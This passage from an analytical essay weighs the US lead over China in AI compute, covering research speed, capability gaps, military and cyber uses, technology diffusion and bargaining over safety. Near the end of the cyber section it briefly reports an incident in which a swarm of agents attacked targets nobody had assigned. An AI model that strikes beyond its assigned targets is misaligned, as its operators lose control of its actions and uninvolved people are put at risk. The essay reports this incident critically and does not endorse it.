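The same laws imply diminishing returns. In their usual form, the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the compute used and *b* is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts that error by the same percentage. A lab that goes from 10,000 chips to 100,000 adds 90,000, and it needs another 900,000 to repeat the improvement.

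National totals also overstate the difference between countries' training runs. RAND pointed out in 2025 that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Most of the rest went to experiments and serving customers.

### More experiments

Researchers also look for methods that get a better model out of the same chips. Anthropic has called these methods "compute multipliers". A method that gives the result of twice the compute has a multiplier of two. Most ideas fail, and researchers usually have to train a model with the new method to find out whether it works, so a lab with more chips can test more ideas at once.

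Parrack estimates that a leading American lab, with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, may do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a lab can't run them all at once.

If research speed grows as compute raised to some power *a*, Parrack's figures give 3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* is about 0.51, which is nearly a square root. A lab would then need about four times the compute to double its research speed and about nine times to triple it.

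Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a simple model with the same exponent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that experiment compute and researchers' labor matter about equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ (experiment compute)^0.5 × (labor)^0.5

With labor held fixed, 3.5 times the compute again gives 1.9 times the research speed. The agreement is reassuring, but both numbers come from rough assumptions, not measurements. The model also suggests that the square-root rule could underestimate the gain in future. Once AI does much of the research, extra compute will supply labor as well as experiments. If both rose 3.5-fold, research would also go 3.5 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because ten copies working in parallel get less done than one researcher working ten times as fast.

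Faster research speeds up model improvement by a smaller factor, because models' ability also depends on how much compute goes into training. If better methods and growth in training compute each normally account for half of progress, research that is 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9), and research that is three times as fast makes it twice as fast.

The threefold figure also assumes that each country does its research as a single project. American labs keep many of their results secret from one another and probably repeat many of the same experiments, so 1.9 is the better estimate for now.

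### More copies at work

Most of these diminishing returns don't apply to deployment, because a copy of a model that answers customers in Ohio doesn't have to wait for a copy that writes software in Texas. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that the number a country can employ depends directly on its compute.

| Compute advantage | Research speed (square root rule) | AI workers |
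|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| 9 to 1 | 3 times | 9 times |

The last column assumes that both countries' models need the same compute for the same work.

Parrack calls the nine-to-one American lead in compute "something of a floor" for deployment. If China put half its compute into research, an American lab could match that and the United States would still have about 17 times as much as China left for deployment. With China's total as 1 and the American total as 9, the calculation is (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17. This assumes that only one American lab matches the Chinese effort. If five labs each did so, the ratio would be (9 − 2.5) / 0.5, or 13.

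Nine times as many AI workers won't necessarily produce nine times the value. Companies will give AI the most profitable jobs first, and extra copies don't help with a task the model can't do. The value also depends on how quickly businesses and government offices adopt AI. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

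### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, which has the longest consistent record, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

A gap in months is the time between an American model reaching some level and a Chinese model matching it. It is hard to measure because labs release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely get the same score. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to estimate it. An analyst can compare the Chinese model with the American model that scored just above it, which tends to make the gap too short, or with the one that scored just below it, which tends to make the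 gap too long. scaling01 prefers the third method, which is to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

Other estimates from 2026 measure the gap differently. Three sources give it as a percentage of the score: Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026); Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026); and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Mozilla looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) discusses where the gap may be heading in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

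| Estimate | Period | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average | Chinese and American models |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% | Top Chinese and American models |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight and closed models from any country |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% | Chinese and American models |
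| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4 months | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | Top Chinese and American models |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Possible lag of Chinese models |

The percentages may describe the same gap as the lags in months, even though they look much smaller. The four-month lag between open-weight and closed models corresponds to 8 ECI points, which is around 5% of the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model from December 2025 that scored about 152. These percentages mean little, though, because the index has no natural zero.

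A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by 14 ECI points a year from September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. Advancing 8 points in four months implies about 24 points a year, so either the frontier has sped up recently or the averages are misleading. If it has sped up, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

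The estimates also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10 to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. Ahmed wrote in November that the gap was widening, and blamed export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the gap for 2026, but I wouldn't put much weight on any claim about the trend.

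All these comparisons use released models. American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released, and China may hide its best work too. CSIS suggests that the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years later.

### Why the lead in models is so much smaller

Comparing the computing power of leading labs, which is the relevant comparison, explains most of the puzzle. The advantage there is about 3.5 to 1, and even that doesn't translate directly into a lead in time.

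According to an older CNAS estimate, better methods and hardware cut the cost of training a model to a given level of ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. A lab with a fixed budget 3.5 times smaller than the leader's could therefore afford to train today's frontier model in ln 3.5 / ln 4 = 0.9 years, or 11 months. If its budget also doubled every year, the wait would be about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average.

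The doubling is only an illustration, and the match is partly luck. Export controls keep the best hardware from Chinese labs, which should make the real wait longer. But the calculation shows that a compute advantage of this size should produce a lag of several months, even if nobody copies anything.

Copying probably matters as well. If American labs made progress 1.45 times as fast, the gap should widen by about five months every year, but the 2026 estimates of the gap are mostly at or below the average since 2023. Something seems to be offsetting the advantage in research speed. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

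To catch up, labs with little compute need methods that help them more than they help better-equipped rivals, or access to what those rivals have learned. Epoch AI notes that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

Timing may explain some of the rest. Most of the world's AI compute is new, and developers need months to produce a finished model with new chips. Models released in 2026 partly reflect the compute available in 2025, so the effect of the latest American buildout may not be visible yet.

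### If one Chinese lab gets the chips

CSIS, which considers concentrated compute more important than national totals, compares the contest to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal arsenals.

Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute, divided equally among five labs, and China has 1 unit, all in one lab. The United States has 9 times as much compute as China, but each American lab has only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese lab. Under the square root rule, an American lab's research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. At the growth rates used earlier for the national lead, the Chinese lab would reach an American lab's current level of compute in six to eight months.

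The result depends heavily on how much each country can really put into frontier work:

| Share of US compute held by the five labs | Share of Chinese compute in one lab | Advantage of each US lab |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.8 to 1 |
| All | Half | 3.6 to 1 |
| Half | Half | 1.8 to 1 |
| Half | All | 0.9 to 1 |

In the last row, the Chinese lab is ahead. The row's assumption about the American lab could be right, since most of the world's AI compute probably runs something other than frontier labs' work. Its assumption that one Chinese lab has all of China's chips is much less plausible, because that would leave none for Alibaba's customers, ByteDance's recommendations or the army. The ratio in the second row is close to Parrack's 3.5 to 1.

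Pooling also has practical problems. China's chips belong to competing companies, are spread across many sites and include incompatible designs from Nvidia and Huawei. The government launched a National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to share capacity across the country. Sharing capacity among many small jobs is easier than using it for one training run, because chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. CSIS reports that China is already training models across several data centers, but that doing this well would take a breakthrough in methods that let sites update a model without waiting for each other.

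CSIS itself thinks pooling chips would work for China only for a while. It judged that China could eventually match American clusters of 300,000 to a million chips, but that by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions, a large part of China's stock at the end of 2025. A mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips would then not be enough. The United States could also pool its compute in an emergency, which would restore its full nine-to-one advantage.

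### Whether the lead compounds

Anthropic, which supports the strategy, says that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. As AI takes over more of the research, better models would help build even better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

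The lead will compound in this way only if AI makes research much faster and Chinese labs don't get the same boost soon afterward. There is now some evidence on how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

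A success rate of 46% suggests only a modest speedup in overall progress. If these tasks were typical of all research work and agents instantly finished the 46% they succeed at, researchers would get through their work 1 / 0.54 = 1.85 times as fast. In Cotra's model, with experiment compute fixed, this would speed up the search for better methods by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by about 1.2. The true effect could be smaller, because people tend to delegate the tasks that agents are good at, or larger, because agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

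Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

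These statements are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true. AI can save engineers a lot of time and help a company release models more often without making the whole research process much faster. The timing may also matter, since the interview came after the report. I trust the report more because its purpose was to assess acceleration, while an executive explaining a run of product launches has a reason to make the technology sound impressive.

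The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

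METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

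Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, calculates that overall progress can double without extra compute only if the search for better methods speeds up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. Labor has to speed up even more, because experiments still need compute. If labor and experiments matter equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the search speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that labor would currently have to speed up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

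Researchers disagree about how much more AI R&D can accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses a model in which compute is the only constraint on better methods, so extra labor, human or AI, adds nothing, and self-improvement through software alone can't take off. A compute lead would still be valuable under those conditions, but it would not reinforce itself.

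Even if progress in American labs did accelerate, the US lead would widen only until Chinese labs accelerated as much. Suppose American progress doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, and China follows the same path seven months behind. After seven months, the gap in ability has doubled from about 8 points to 16, but the lag is still seven months. The lag would grow only if Chinese labs got a smaller boost, which is plausible because they have less compute to run experiments and AI researchers. Distillation would tend to shorten the lag by giving Chinese labs some of the stronger models' abilities without the research that produced them.

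## How the lead is meant to produce military and long-term technological power

American AI models were about four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026. Supporters of the compute lead expect that margin, and the extra AI workers that American chips can run, to strengthen the armed forces of the United States and its allies and then keep them ahead for decades. Evidence, mainly from cybersecurity, supports the early steps of this argument, but the later steps are forecasts.

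| What better or more numerous AI should bring | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An edge in cyber operations | AI finds large numbers of flaws in real software |
| Faster intelligence and targeting | US forces used AI in Iran, but its effect on the outcome is unknown |
| Better autonomous weapons | Both countries are buying and organizing, with few public results |
| Much faster weapons research | Forecast |
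| Deterrence or dominance | Forecast |
| A lead that sustains itself for decades | Forecast |

### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of the argument in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give a country billions of automated scientists. They would work on weapons day and night and make decades of military progress in a few years.

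Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

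This only works if AI speeds up weapons research enormously. The gap in weapons technology, measured in years of normal progress, is roughly the lead in AI multiplied by the speedup:

| Lead in AI | Weapons research at normal speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 6 years |
| 24 months | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Aschenbrenner assumes that progress will speed up at least tenfold, fitting a century of progress into less than a decade. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before applies to software, where experiments are quick. Weapons developers also have to build and test hardware, so even a twofold speedup may be too high an estimate for them today. Reaching a technological gap like the one in the Gulf War therefore requires both a 24-month lead, the top of the 12-to-24-month range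 Anthropic hopes for, and a speedup that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. After leaving OpenAI, he founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

Dario Amodei focuses more on what happens if China gets ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would then be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed slowing American development while keeping the export controls, so that authoritarian states don't build powerful AI first.

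In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic claimed that a government which controls a new model can put its abilities "onto the field in weeks, not years", whether in targeting, drone swarms or finding software flaws. It also claimed that better AI speeds up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI should widen the lead in those fields too. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which a large advantage deters aggression, rather than a single moment of victory.

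### What the Pentagon wants compute for

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a version of this argument in January 2026. In his AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lists AI computing among America's "core asymmetric advantages" and promises substantial spending on it, from data centers to equipment in the field. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs ‘AI-First’ Military Strategy* reported that the plans could include data centers on military bases.

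The memo sets up seven projects that show what the computing power is for. Among them are:

- Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies test new ways to fight with and against AI
- Agent Network, which is to build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes
- Ender's Foundry, for simulations of combat against opponents with AI
- Open Arsenal, which aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years"
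- GenAI.mil, a portal that gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models

Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making AI do what its operators intend.

The most detailed account of AI in combat is a court statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a lawsuit about a power plant. Stanley said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, helped US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Grok runs inside the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence software. Its users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or about six million pages of text.

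Stanley gave few details of what Grok did, and the Justice Department filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit against the plant that powers xAI's data centers. The statement is good evidence that American forces use AI on a large scale in war, but it doesn't show how many of those 2,000 targets they would have hit without AI.

Processing two billion tokens a day also takes very little computing power. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token. If Grok uses a trillion parameters per token, which is probably an overestimate, that makes 4 × 10^21 operations a day. An H100 running at a quarter of its peak 8-bit speed does about 4 × 10^19 a day, so roughly 100 of them would be enough. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, 10,000 chips would be enough, less than 0.1% of the American stock at the end of 2025.

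Even if all three million Pentagon staff ran agents that each consumed a million tokens a day, they would need 150,000 H100s by the same arithmetic, a little over 1% of the stock. The armed forces of either country could run today's models without a national lead in compute. Such a lead matters to them mainly because it helps train better models. Stanley's own argument was that xAI would lose the capacity to train new versions of Grok if the power plant had to close.

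### How quickly armed forces adopt new models

Hegseth's memo requires the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That is close to Anthropic's "weeks", but the Pentagon moved more slowly in 2026. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on August 31, nearly eight months after the memo (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

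A country's best models may also be unavailable to its armed forces. The memo directs the department to use models that are free of company policies limiting lawful military uses. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If a military takes eight months to adopt a model, or stops using models from one of its country's leading developers, it can easily lose the whole benefit of a seven-month national lead.

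Anthropic could reply that these were delays in contracts and paperwork, and that a government would move faster in a crisis. That is plausible for software, because a new targeting model can run on the same computers as the old one. It is less plausible for hardware such as drones, which have to be manufactured.

### How China's military uses AI

The best public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and military AI comes from its requests to suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have read thousands of them. The requests from 2023 and 2024 mostly had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, according to CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”*. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. The PLA also wants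 AI that advises commanders, partly to make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give examples of what units have asked for:

- a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek to translate, extract information, analyze flight paths and compare images
- a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles
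- a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration"
- 16 Nvidia H100s to model radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen

One argument for limiting China's access to American compute is that the PLA uses models from commercial labs that depend partly on American chips. Slowing those labs would therefore also slow the PLA's progress in AI.

The details of the requests suggest the effect is likely to be smaller. Smugglers could easily supply sixteen chips, and a lead in total national computing power, however large, would not prevent that. Translation and image comparison don't need the newest model, so a seven-month lag may hinder the PLA little in such work. It would hinder the PLA more in tasks at the limit of what models can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

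Requests for AI systems also don't prove that the PLA has them. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents can't show how widely the PLA uses these systems. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products existed, according to its report carried by The Jerusalem Post. But the interest clearly comes from China's top leadership. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). The same source describes an article by a Chinese general who wants AI to automate battlefield decisions in real time.

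Chinese military researchers also train their own systems on the outputs of American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported on more than 80 papers and patents in which they did this with OpenAI and Anthropic models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that a rival can do this without breaking into the Pentagon, because the commercial models behind its systems are open to the public. The better those models are, the more a rival can gain by copying them.

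### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the one area where a new model has produced a large and measurable change. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic reported these results for its own product, but a count of fixed bugs is hard to inflate.

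Anthropic's military argument is that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have searched American infrastructure for weaknesses before anyone knew to fix them.

The number of copies matters here as well as their quality. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from November 2025, argues that an AI agent can be worth running even if each attempt is far less likely to succeed than a good human team's, because attempts are cheap. For that reason, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expects strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant compute. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With nine times the compute, a country can make 900 attempts for every 100 its rival makes:

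| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 900 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

Extra compute makes no difference against easy targets, because both sides can break in. It helps most where only one attempt in a hundred or a thousand works. The benefit is smaller than it would be if attempts were independent, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way. A better model can also raise each attempt's chance of success, which may help more than running additional copies.

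The Firefox result was a success for defense, and defenders will probably get much of the benefit from being first. At the current lag, they have roughly half a year to find and repair their flaws before the rival's models catch up. Browser makers can update most of their users in that time, but water utilities and power companies with old equipment may need longer. A government that wants to attack, however, has to keep flaws secret to use them, which leaves its own systems exposed to the same flaws.

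There is less evidence for attacks, and some of it comes from training exercises, which show intent more than ability. Anthropic says the Chinese government already uses AI to hack companies and governments abroad. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a November 2026 report by two US House committees found that the PLA uses DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber exercises, and that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the AI developer Zhipu.

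Amodei describes a 2026 event, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. It wasn't a government attack, and the economic damage was minimal, but it is worrying because a military that can't keep its agents on their assigned targets doesn't fully control its weapons.

### Drones, factories and minerals

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, assesses Amodei's argument as a debate judge would. Bauschard accepts that democracies need strong AI and should not stop while China continues, but calls the path from a Chinese lead to Chinese domination an "incomplete link chain". A higher benchmark score doesn't produce a drone, because someone has to obtain the minerals, make the components, power the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the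 war. Bauschard would replace "who leads in AI?" with narrower questions, such as whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, survives countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

This objection applies especially well to drones, Amodei's own example. A cheap weapon's value depends on the exchange ratio, which compares what each side spends to destroy what the other side has. If $5,000 drones can destroy a $5 million vehicle, the attacker can lose hundreds of them per vehicle and still spend less than the defender loses. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls against weaponizing AI, concludes that rivals don't need to match American spending on compute or frontier models to become dangerous. A small model that runs on the drone itself may be good enough.

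The Pentagon seems to agree about the economics. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planning effort is named after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027, and it still needs a commander, new career fields and authority from Congress.

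China is strong in the things Bauschard lists. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. He said China had built the equivalent of the whole US power grid in four years (Chan, 2026, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks American firms have some of the best robotics models but may struggle to manufacture at the same scale.

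Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection. He argues that once AI can run robots well, robots could build factories that build more robots, and the leader in AI would soon outproduce everyone else, with "millions of missile interceptors" and "billions of drones". Today's industrial base would then hardly matter.

The reply is incomplete because the first robot factories need motors, batteries, sensors and machine tools, which China already makes in great numbers. A Chinese model seven months behind could start the same expansion from a larger base. The robot argument favors the United States only if its lead in AI is longer than the time China would save by already having the supply chain. Nobody knows how long either would be for AI capable of driving such an expansion. The objection hardly applies to cyber operations and intelligence, which need few factories beyond those that make chips.

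### Whether spreading AI matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing the best models matters much in the long run. In the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which improve many industries at once. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarizes Ding's conclusion that countries gain power more by spreading such a technology widely through their economies than by making the breakthrough.

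Ding's cases include Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but American industry adopted machine tools more widely and the United States became the largest industrial power. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. The United States spread computers through more of its economy and stayed ahead. In both cases, engineers who could apply the technology in ordinary firms mattered a great deal.

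These changes took decades, and Ding told the South China Morning Post in early 2026 that AI will be a "diffusion marathon" too. If so, a seven-month lead in models matters little. Compute would still matter, because a country needs chips to run AI in its hospitals and factories, but the number of chips would matter less than whether people there knew how to use them.

China's policy fits Ding's theory better than America's does. China's "AI Plus" program aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government, and Chan testified that building AI that matches humans at everything is not Chinese policymakers' main goal. A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese labs to make models that need less computing power to run, and many of these models are open-weight. China has also made AI in robots and other machines a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.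 Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute".

Ding is skeptical that China's policy of adoption will succeed. The Wire China introduces an interview with him by saying that the United States is better at spreading key technologies, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that China does much worse at this than people commonly assume. Ding's theory therefore weakens the case for focusing on frontier models, but it does not predict that China will win.

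The available figures on AI use are crude because they show how many people use AI but not what they use it for. A factory that redesigns its production line around AI benefits more than a thousand people who ask a chatbot for recipes do. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China. That is 57.9 million users in the United States and 150.4 million in China, so the United States leads per person, but China has 2.6 times as many users.

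Supporters of the compute lead have two reasonable answers to Ding. First, more compute also helps with adoption, because it lets a country run more AI workers and serve more foreign customers. Anthropic lists domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts of the competition for this reason. Second, AI could spread much faster than steam or electricity did. Factories had to replace their machinery to use electric motors, while a company can start using a new model the day it comes out, and a sufficiently capable AI could do some of the work of adapting the business. Microsoft claims that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Ding's history is a good guide to AI as a tool, but it may not apply if AI can replace the engineers whose scarcity slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

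### Whether the lead could become permanent

The most ambitious claim is that a large enough lead in AI would permanently settle the balance of power. Writers on the subject call this a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how, beyond some point, the leader's AI could be so capable that the leader can hold or widen the gap indefinitely. It quotes Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead could become durable.

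Supporters describe three ways a lead in computing could produce lasting military and technological power. AI could speed up its own development, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader's economy could grow so fast that rivals become insignificant. Or the leader could use a brief period of superiority to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them.

Faster economic growth, like faster AI research, doesn't widen the lead measured in months if the follower later speeds up as much. Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of percent a year in the leading country. If two economies of equal size both reach 30% growth, one of them *L* years later, the leader ends up 1.3^*L* times as large, ignoring ordinary growth before that. A two-year lead makes it 1.7 times as large, and a seven-month lead 1.17 times. The ratio stays the same while both keep growing at 30%. For the lead to become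 overwhelming, the follower has to grow more slowly, perhaps because it has fewer chips, or the leader has to stop it.

Anthropic suggests a gentler way for a lead to sustain itself. Other countries would prefer to partner with the country that has the best AI, which would enlarge that country's market and coalition, and talented researchers would move to where the best work happens. This probably happens to some extent already, but it depends on allies wanting to stay and researchers being able to immigrate, and owning chips ensures neither.

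Disarming a rival is the only one of the three routes that could work quickly, and it would have to overcome nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this by using better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. No country has any of these abilities today. The attack would also have to be almost perfect, because destroying 99% of a rival's 600 warheads would leave six, enough to destroy several cities. Even a leader who was very confident of success would have good reason not to try, and a rival that saw such an attack coming might act first.

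How much power the lead produces depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that superintelligence would transform geopolitics if it arrived within three to five years, but that it is "not a given". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Lasting dominance requires both kinds of forecast to be right, because governments would have to recognize the advantage, take control of it and be willing to use it.

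Bauschard adds that Amodei treats AI as possibly uncontrollable when writing about safety, but as a tool the state controls when writing about China. The two positions can be consistent if control is difficult but achievable, which is roughly Amodei's view. But a lead of months would produce lasting dominance only if AI were very powerful, and the more powerful it is, the less anyone can assume that the country that built it will control it.

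## How the lead is meant to buy time for safety and bargaining power

Supporters also argue that a large enough lead would let the United States slow down to make its AI systems safe and still stay ahead, and would let it bargain with China from a strong position. In 2026 American models were only months ahead, which was too little to allow much of a slowdown, so the best argument for slowing down now relies on the much larger lead in chips. The evidence on bargaining is mixed. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to slow down.

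### A margin to spend

Dario Amodei argued in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a lead over China could give the United States time to work on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, both would keep pushing ahead because AI has so much economic and military value. The United States would have to worry about unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination at the same time. With a two-year lead, it might spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead.

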